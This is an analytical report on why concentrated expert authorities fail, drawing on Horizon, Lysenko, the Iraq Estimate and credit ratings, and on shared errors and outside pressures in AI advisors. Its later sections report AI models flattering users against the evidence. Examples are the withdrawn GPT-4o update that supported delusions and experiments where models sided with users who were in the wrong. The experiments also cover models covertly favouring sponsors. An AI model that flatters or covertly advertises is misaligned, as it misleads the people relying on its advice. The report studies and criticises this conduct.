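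Coyne blamed bugs and defects for at least 61 of Wolstenholme's 90 calls to the Horizon helpline. ITV News' *IT expert says Post Office 'covered up' report showing software flaws* (2024) reports that the Post Office's lawyers asked whether he was likely to change his opinion, and he said no. He had wanted to compare her calls with those from other branches, but the Law Gazette reports that he couldn't get a list. His report covered one branch, so it couldn't prove that Horizon was failing across the country, though the missing list could have provided much of that evidence. Fifteen years later, Coyne examined Horizon again in *Expert Report of Jason Coyne* (2018), this time for the postmasters who were suing the Post Office.

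The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes had gone on for more than a year before the CIA's director, George Tenet, learned of it during the drafting of the Estimate, according to Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Robert Jervis's book on intelligence failures. In China, the Party's open letter of September 1980 asked couples to have one child so that the population would stay below 1.2 billion. Liang Zhongtang thought the country could meet that target without a one-child limit, according to Xu's *Two-child study quells fears of a baby boom* (2013).

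The credit ratings fit this pattern least well, since even the surveillance team, which had sound doubts, was still far from the right answer.

Hindsight makes dissenters seem more reliable than they are, because people remember the ones who turned out to be right. Suppose an authority makes 1,000 judgements and gets 950 right, and that informed critics object to 60% of its mistakes and 20% of its correct judgements. They raise 30 objections to mistakes and 190 to correct judgements, so an objection is justified only about 14% of the time. An authority that gave in to every objection would do worse than one that ignored them all. But a judgement that draws an objection is still about five times as likely to be wrong as one that doesn't, so the authority has good reason to recheck it.

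Checking would usually have taken little effort. The Soviet government could have waited for a few seasons of trials, and the CIA could have obtained the Italian rocket's specifications. S&P could have run its old mortgage securities through its new model. China's planners could have asked for a projection of later births with longer gaps between them. The people in charge declined or neglected to make these checks, which is a stronger criticism than that they should have believed the critics.

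### What capture explains

Capture explains a great deal about Lysenko after 1935 and about the Post Office's defence of Horizon, and part of what happened to the credit ratings. It may explain why the American intelligence agencies became so certain about Iraq, but it doesn't explain why they first believed Iraq had the weapons. How much it explains in China depends on what the leaders had decided before they saw Song's projections, which nobody without access to the archives knows.

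In several cases an honest mistake came first, and capture then made it hard to correct. Respected plant scientists called vernalisation promising before Stalin took any interest in Lysenko. Horizon had bugs before the Post Office prosecuted anyone on its evidence, and most of the mortgage business shared the raters' view of house prices. An interested party doesn't have to invent an error if it can find one that suits it and make that one hard to correct. The exception is the extra AAA that analysts added above their own model's limit, where the wish to please customers seems to have created new errors.

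Governments don't always get the answers they want. Before the war, the Bush administration also claimed that Iraq was an ally of al-Qaeda. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Paul Pillar's argument that the American agencies didn't believe this. According to Pillar, they also thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to use his supposed weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the Americans invaded. Pillar was defending his former colleagues, so his account deserves some caution. If he is right, the same analysts resisted the government on al-Qaeda but gave it what it wanted on weapons, probably because they already agreed with it about the weapons.

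### When a second source helps

Strong competition among the three rating agencies made some of their ratings worse, even though Koppl argues that a monopoly expert is more dangerous than competing experts. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P became more generous as Fitch gained market share. The two older agencies' ratings also followed the risk implied by market prices less closely and became worse at predicting default.

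Careful credit rating agencies lost customers to lenient ones. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality".

Ratings of government debt may be an exception. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that agencies have a weaker tendency to inflate these ratings for market share. This may be because a government's finances are fairly public, so investors can more easily notice a generous rating.

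More sources didn't help much in Iraq either when they relied on the same evidence, as the foreign intelligence services did. The United Nations inspectors would have helped if Washington had listened, because they visited the sites themselves and their reputation depended on being right about what was there.

A second source therefore has to reach its own judgement and benefit from being accurate. Koppl partly accounts for this when he warns that a single powerful buyer can spoil competition among experts. The ratings case shows that several buyers can also spoil it if they all want the same answer.

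### The trouble with studying only failures

All five cases are famous because they went wrong, which limits what anyone can learn from them. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes describes this problem as selecting on the outcome. Political scientists who want to explain revolutions, for example, often study only countries that had one. Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

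This can mislead badly. Suppose a country asks experts to settle 1,000 questions and sends 800 of those questions to a single source.

| | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a single source | 16 | 784 | 2% |
| Questions with several sources | 10 | 190 | 5% |

Single sources account for 16 of the 26 failures, or 62%, even though they fail less than half as often as the alternative. They dominate the list only because people use them so much. A historian who collects only the failures would naturally conclude that single sources are dangerous, because comparing failure rates requires counting the successes too.

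All five cases involve both concentrated authority and failure, so they can't show that concentration makes failure more likely. At most, they show how a failure unfolds once a concentrated source has made a mistake.

The table also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. Every case in it has an ending, but only because a failure that never ended would still look like ordinary expertise. The cases therefore can't show that the truth always comes out, or that it does so within 30 years. Undiscovered failures probably also differ from known ones. A source that controls its own records can hide mistakes for longer, so capture may be more common among the undiscovered failures.

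For intelligence, at least, researchers have counted the successes. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that one assessment unit made over about six years. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning events the analysts called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. The analysts also distinguished well between things that would happen and things that wouldn't.

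A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that the researchers could turn into numbers. These forecasts were also accurate, and if anything the analysts were underconfident, the opposite of the error in the Iraq Estimate. Easy topics don't seem to explain the result, since the forecasts in the reports' key judgements were as good as the rest.

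One unit's record doesn't show that the agencies that wrote the Estimate were reliable, and predicting an event is different from working out what a secretive state has hidden. But a reader who knew only about Iraq would expect intelligence analysts to be wrong far more often than the analysts in this unit were.

### How far comparisons inside a case can help

A within-case comparison contrasts a part of one failure that went wrong with a similar part that didn't, or two parts that differ in one suspected cause. It includes some of the successes that a list of disasters leaves out, and it holds many other factors constant.

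| Case | What the comparison sets side by side | What it suggests | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Two teams with the same model and the same securities | Contact with customers made ratings modestly worse | Both teams shared the same view of housing |
| Iraq's weapons | The same agencies on weapons and on al-Qaeda | Political demand alone didn't decide the answer | The evidence on the two questions differed |
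| Lysenko | Biology and physics under Stalin | Useful results and strong institutions protected scientists | Physicists had several advantages at once |
| One-child policy | Yicheng and a weighted mix of five similar places | A second child mattered much less than Song's model implied | Enforcement was loose at first |
| Horizon | Prosecutions by the Post Office and by public prosecutors | An independent prosecutor gave limited protection | Both relied on Fujitsu's evidence |

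The comparison between the two rating teams is the most convincing, because so little else differed between them. The Yicheng comparison is also fairly good, although the policy in force there was looser than the written rules. Qin and Wang note that more than half of the second children born in the county in the first ten years had no permit, because their parents had married too early or hadn't waited long enough. The comparison with Soviet physics is much weaker, because we can't tell from history which of the physicists' advantages saved them.

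*Insights and Pitfalls* points out that arguments about selection bias often get stuck because the two sides have different comparisons in mind, and that is the case here. The other team at the same agency is the right comparison for testing whether dealing with customers inflated CDO ratings, and it doesn't matter much for that test that the ratings are a famous failure. But comparisons within a failure can't show how often concentrated authorities fail. To estimate that, a researcher would need a list of concentrated authorities drawn up without knowing how they turned out.

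### An authority that works: weather forecasting

Nobody has such a list, but it would certainly include weather forecasting. A few large centres produce the global forecasts that most other forecasts depend on, and these keep getting better even though hardly any of their users could check the physics.

A centre first estimates the present state of the atmosphere from observations and its own last short-range forecast. A computer then solves the equations for air movement and heat at about half a billion points, one short time step after another. Small errors at the start grow quickly, so the centre runs the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If the results stay close together, users can be fairly confident in the forecast, but if they scatter, the centre can say that the forecast is uncertain.

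Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They measure accuracy by the correlation between the forecast and actual patterns of air pressure about 5 kilometres up, after subtracting the normal values for the place and season. They count a correlation above 60% as useful and above 80% as highly accurate.

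They attribute part of this progress to routine checking. Forecasters compare each day's forecast with what happened, all over the world, so they know where they failed and can test whether a change to the model helps. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports such comparisons for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European states run together. Over 20 years, the share of its temperature forecasts with large errors, roughly those more than 5°C out, fell from about 7% to 3%.

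Haiden and his colleagues score the centre they work for, ECMWF, much as raters and intelligence agencies judged their own work, but other people can check the scores. Forecasting centres exchange results under common standards set by the World Meteorological Organization. ECMWF also publishes its results online and presents them every year to a committee of its member states, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The 2025 evaluation reports that some rivals do better at forecasting rain and surface weather a day or two ahead.

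These rivals are useful in a way the rating agencies were not. According to *Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction*, friendly competition and shared information make forecasts improve faster than they would at a single centre. A forecasting centre can't gain much by predicting better weather than it expects, because everyone will see what the weather turns out to be.

The same scores helped the ECMWF decide how far to trust AI. It ran machine-learning models, including ones from Google DeepMind and Huawei, alongside its physics-based model and compared all their forecasts with the observed weather. It put its own AI model into service in February 2025 and added a version that produces many forecasts at once that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller with AI than with the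 physics model. The AI models predict the path of tropical cyclones better but tend to underestimate their strength. Users therefore know which forecast to prefer for which purpose, and the centre still runs both kinds of model.

### Is fast feedback the deciding factor?

Fast feedback is an attractive explanation because it also fits other parts of the record. The rating agencies did much better with company bonds, where they had decades of defaults to learn from, than with new kinds of mortgage security. Physicists could show in a single morning that a bomb worked.

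But several of the failures had fast feedback too. Soviet scientists ran some field trials, which take a season. Postmasters counted their cash at the end of every trading period, and Fujitsu's engineers once found a bug within three days of seeing a complaint. The inspectors in Iraq needed only a few months. The evidence was available early, but the people who relied on the source ignored it, explained it away or never received it.

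Weather forecasting has three advantages besides speed. The outcome is hard to dispute, the people who record it have no stake in whether the forecast was right, and all the scores are collected where anyone can compare them. A postmaster with a shortfall had none of these advantages, because the cause was open to dispute, the Post Office decided whom to blame, and each branch saw only its own losses.

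The ECMWF's seasonal forecasts give a rough idea of what happens when feedback is slow. Forecasts for a whole winter can be tested only once a year, and the one for 2024–25 missed unusual cold in North America. The main reason is that the atmosphere is much harder to predict months ahead, rather than that forecasters lack practice. But the centre reported the miss along with its successes, so it kept an honest record despite the slow feedback. The comparison suggests that who checks the forecasts matters at least as much as how quickly the results come in. One successful authority can't prove this, and weather forecasting also benefits from well-understood physics, which no one has for house prices or family size.

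### Claims to test on AI advisors

The cases are better at suggesting claims than at proving them. Researchers can test these five on AI advisors.

1. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The claim is wrong if two models err together no more often than independent advisors with the same accuracy would.
2. Asking a second model helps only to the extent that it errs on different questions, and companies will build such models only if accuracy pays. It would count against this if adding near-copies improved the answers just as much.
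3. AI advisors lean towards the answer that a user, customer, owner or government wants, especially when nobody can easily check it. An experimenter can change what the user seems to want, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.
4. AI advice improves fastest on questions where the outcome soon becomes clear and someone outside the company records it. If models improve just as quickly on questions that nobody can score, feedback matters less than weather forecasting suggests.
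5. Users will notice serious faults well before the institution that relies on the system admits them, and the faults will last longest where rules make people follow the advice or where users can't see one another's complaints. Dated complaints and corrections from many systems, including the ones that turned out to be sound, would show whether this is true.

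## Shared errors among AI models

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question. A matching answer is good evidence only if the second model could have avoided the first one's mistake. In tests on exam questions, legal problems and numerical estimates, AI models were wrong on the same questions far more often than equally accurate independent advisors would be. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much harm it does.

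### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong, which excludes agreement on right answers. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models choosing among them at random would match one time in three. With ten options, they would match one time in nine.

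The answers came from two public leaderboards that rank AI models. Stanford University runs one, HELM, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, runs the other.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Same wrong answer, expected by chance | 33% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong answer, observed on average | 60% | 42.3% |

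Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more wrong answers than others did. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even after Kim and colleagues had allowed for company and design. Some pairs matched for no visible reason. For example, a Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between them.

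Faulty answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect. If a key marks a wrong option as correct, good models will all choose the right one, and the scorer will record a shared mistake. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose those.

Their measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters just as much to a user. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose the second model is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, and that when both are wrong they pick the same option 60% of the time, as on HELM. An agreed answer is then right about 91% of the time, which is still better than the 80% from one model. The second opinion is more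 useful when the models disagree, which happens on about 21% of the questions, because the first model's answer is then right only 38% of the time.

### Polling many models

If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 real models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

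Studies of Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city, gave a similar result. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on such questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases. If the errors had been independent, averaging the models' answers would have made the bias almost four times smaller, but averaging hardly reduced it on three of the four question sets. Errors were no more alike within model families than across them, so picking models from different families would not have helped. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain the result.

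Some figures of this kind measure overall agreement rather than shared error. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were related to cryptography, and their answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The calculation counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so five perfect models would have counted as one.

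The greatest risk for people who use several models as a safeguard is that all of them will be wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A Gaussian copula, a formula that estimates the chance of many simultaneous failures from the correlations between pairs, predicts a far lower rate from the same data. Financial firms used the same kind of formula for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). With only 16 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 5.4%, but the observed rate was still higher than predicted when the sample contained just one model from each company.

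### AI forecasts and human forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI forecasters make similar errors and whether people adopt those errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025.

Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between the errors of each pair of models was 0.77. By the usual formula, that makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3. The correlation was almost the same without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

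The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. If two forecasters picked their numbers at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the outcomes were yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from a work published before Metaculus existed. A fairer comparison would use individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions. The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

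Spiro looked for effects on people using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By February 2023, the Metaculus users' combined forecasts had moved slightly closer to the models' answers than they were before that November. They had also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no clear effect of the models.

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. ChatGPT was about two months old when the second set of forecasts began, and the models in the comparison came later. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy a model, since their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

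Spiro also compared human and AI bias by subject. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, people and models both overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25 percentage points, and their biases across five subjects had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subjects are too few to establish this, and a run of surprising outcomes would have pushed both sets of errors in the same direction. If Spiro is right, a model is unlikely to catch a mistake that most people already make.

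### Hard questions or similar models?

Differences in question difficulty can make even independent models fail together. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and two models each get 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and each model gets only 25% right. Overall, each model is wrong 40% of the time. Within each half their errors are independent, yet when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 71% of the time, because the questions that one model gets wrong are mostly hard ones.

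*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, accounting for each question's estimated difficulty. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors.

However, the estimate of difficulty comes from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the shared error disappears from the results. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models appeared independent of one another, and their correlation emerged only as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

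On HELM, the test could not distinguish independent models from models too alike for it to work. The Hugging Face models were more varied, and some excess agreement remained among them. This agreement followed who had built the models rather than which subjects the models were good at, so shared origins probably account for part of it.

The choice of baseline matters more to someone looking for the cause of shared errors than to someone who wants advice. When models tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A model with different training could correct a blind spot, but it would probably also fail on questions that are simply hard. It would help to know whether human experts choose the same wrong options, but neither study tested this.

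### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm, or of several built from the same parts, for nearly all decisions of a certain kind. Much of the theory is about hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm chooses between its own algorithm and a more accurate one available to both.

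Suppose two firms are hiring from the same three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. An algorithm ranks the excellent candidate either first or last. Each firm's own algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, independently of the other's, while a shared algorithm does so 80% of the time. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Firm 2 uses its own algorithm | Firm 2 uses the shared one |
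|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its own algorithm | 42% each | Firm 1: 36%, Firm 2: 56% |
| Firm 1 uses the shared one | Firm 1: 56%, Firm 2: 36% | 40% each |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, instead of the 42% chance it would have if they used separate algorithms. With separate algorithms, the firms miss her only if both algorithms are wrong about her, which happens 16% of the time. The shared algorithm is wrong about her 20% of the time, and then neither firm hires her.

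### The case for worrying less

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the common objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem, even though Manish Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 model. The best-known objection is that a single algorithm could shut someone out of every job. They reply that monoculture doesn't change the number of jobs. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so as many people end up without work as before.

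A simulation by Kim and colleagues partly supports them. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. But in a version where each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because those with offers had more to choose from.

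Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can bring in more information, but point out that real algorithms don't err independently, so a monoculture loses less than the theory assumes. A firm can also profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm has missed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. A single algorithm could also combine many others. Hedden and Raghavan found in simulations that firms hired the best people when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, but concede that collecting those estimates might be impractical.

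Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to an objection about learning. Suppose people keep choosing between two options, and everyone sees the same record of past results. If the better option has bad luck early on, they may all abandon it and never discover their mistake. If they are split into groups with separate records, it is more likely that at least one group will keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better. In practice the danger is smaller, because online platforms run experiments and some people ignore recommendations.

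Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion doesn't apply to advice. It works because a job that one applicant loses goes to another, but there is no limit on how many people can receive the same wrong medical answer. They recognise that settings without such limits differ, and they leave medicine to future work.

The trap in the 2021 model also applies only partly to AI advice, because it depends on two firms wanting the same candidate. Patients who ask about a drug aren't competing, so each is better off with the more accurate AI model. But if they all use it, no one gets a different answer that might make the others question theirs.

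### Ways to get a different answer

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one training set can produce several models that rarely all fail on the same case, and found that the answer depends on why a model fails.

Training more models on the same data won't supply information the data lack. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people will miss the group 37% of the time, and when it does, every model trained on that sample will lack data about the group. A sample of 5,000 will miss it only 0.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this need for more data.

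A model can also fail because of the random numbers used in training, and then retraining on the same data with new ones can help. The proof requires a replicable method. This means that, with the same random numbers, the method nearly always gives the same answer on a given case, whichever sample it learned from. Let q be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, with q below one half, and ρ the largest chance that two samples lead to different answers. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the chance that k models all get it wrong is at most

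(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, three models trained on the same data would all fail together at most 0.8% of the time. Three models trained on separate data would all fail together about 0.01% of the time.

These theorems cover programs that sort cases into two classes, so they don't apply directly to chatbots. But the big language models all learn from large parts of the same public internet. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

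Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can choose which models to consult. According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), the most accurate models would be the best choice if their errors were independent, but a weaker, more varied group can do better when errors are correlated. In one example, a group of models from different families with an average accuracy of 72% reaches the right answer, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all the GPT models in it make the same mistake.

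On questions of value, changing the request may help more than changing the model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries which of several answers they preferred, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular and individualist values, and fitted only 41% of those preferences. When a model gave four ordinary answers, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Greater variety shows users that other answers exist, though it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

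### Closer to the raters than to Curveball

Shared errors among AI models look more like the credit raters' shared view of housing than like the case for Iraq's mobile factories, which rested almost entirely on one source, Curveball. Like the raters, AI companies work separately but learn from much of the same material, and a gap in it can mislead all of them. A single source may also mislead many models if they learn from the same false web page, but none of these researchers traced a shared error to a single document.

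As with the two bonds, someone who looks only at each model's accuracy will underestimate the chance that all the models on a panel fail.

Unlike Moody's and S&P, which investors rarely saw disagree about a AAA tranche, AI models still disagree often enough to be useful. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right nearly every time. But people have to ask more than one model to see the disagreement, and most of the traffic goes to ChatGPT.

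## Pressure on AI advice from users, payers, owners and states

AI models can share a mistake that nobody wanted, but other mistakes serve someone's interests. A wrong answer may be what the user hoped to hear, what an advertiser paid for, what the company's owner believes or what a government allows. The evidence on these four influences is uneven. Researchers have measured flattery in experiments with thousands of people, but the idea that a model could be secretly loyal to one person still rests mostly on argument.

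### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can come from ordinary training, without anyone programming it. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each new answer. The company then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If people slightly prefer to hear that they are right, answers that agree with them score slightly higher.

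Training can turn that slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects them half the time, and that raters choose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. Companies usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, with a setting called β. In an idealised version of the method, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

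(0.55/0.45)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing go from even to about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model agrees 88% of the time. The raters chose the candid answer in 45% of comparisons, but the model gives it 12% of the time.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer human raters would choose.

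### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users so heavily that, according to VentureBeat (2025), it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

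Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results looked fine, although no test measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI corrected the model quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. By then, many users had complained. ChatGPT's users could post their conversations the same day and see that other people had the same problem, whereas the postmasters who used Horizon waited about nine years before a magazine published their stories together.

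Public exposure worked this well partly because the flattery was crude. Users in the trial had liked the update, and a milder version might have pleased them just as much without producing replies striking enough to post.

OpenAI had also published a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section against sycophancy. The Spec didn't stop the release, because no test enforced that section, but it gave critics a standard to hold the company to. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users like it.

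OpenAI said in its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Longer-term feedback would help only if people eventually notice that a flattering answer has misled them, and someone who takes bad advice about a quarrel may never notice.

### What flattery does to its users

The best experiments on this come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters. The models endorsed what the user had done, or proposed to do, 49% more often than people did. These included 2,000 questions from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but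 the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read one AI reply. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. Some participants got a model that endorsed what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved. The table shows how much endorsement changed the average ratings.

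| | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Some participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read criticism.

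These figures compare a flattering adviser with a critical one. The experiments included no neutral adviser because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, and some of the endorsed participants may have been right. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not what they did.

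Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Telling them a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. The effect was stronger for people who thought the adviser was objective, and many participants described a model that had only echoed their views with words like "objective" and "honest".

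A rival model is therefore a weak protection against sycophancy. If users prefer to be told that they are right, a company that trains its model to disagree may lose them to one that doesn't, as careful rating agencies lost issuers to lenient ones. OpenAI found this out in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. On prompts meant to provoke flattery, it reported, sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. So many users protested at losing the older model that OpenAI gave it back to paying subscribers within days, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer as well. (Not all of them were asking for flattery. Some missed the older model's style, or had built their work around it.)

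The 11 models in the experiments were of GPT-4o's generation, so the 51% doesn't describe the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's figures suggest that a company can reduce the problem when it tries. But the company produced these figures itself, and its prompts differed from the forum's disputes, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 51%. Running the same 2,000 disputes on each new model would show whether the rate is falling and would cost very little.

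### Advertising in the answers

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers or let advertisers see anyone's conversations. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The next month Anthropic promised to keep its model, Claude, free of ads.

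A company could deliberately break such a promise by instructing its model to favour a sponsor. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that models instructed to work advertisements into their replies scored only about 2% lower on some benchmarks, so a drop in quality would not reveal the practice. People who tried such a chatbot also had trouble spotting the ads.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. Asking for a table of the options, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), stopped the models from favouring the sponsored product. The main exception was when the sponsored product was harmful, a problem that comparing the alternatives doesn't solve. This defence also depends on users suspecting that a chatbot may be trying to sell them something, and few people who ask one for advice do.

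Both experiments tested models that researchers had set up to advertise, so they show what a sponsor's instruction can do but not whether OpenAI is keeping its promise about the live service. An outsider could check by repeatedly asking the same shopping questions from free accounts and from ad-free subscriptions, then counting how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. A higher count on the free accounts would be evidence that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

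That comparison would not detect a slower influence. A company that sells ads earns more when people talk to its chatbot longer, and flattery makes them want to come back. Advertising could therefore make advice worse in both free and paid accounts, even if no advertiser asks for a particular answer.

### Who pays the auditors of AI companies?

Independent audits are one way to check promises that outsiders can't verify themselves. Illinois and California both passed laws on auditing AI companies in 2026, but neither law stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. The same arrangement caused trouble in credit ratings, where issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities.

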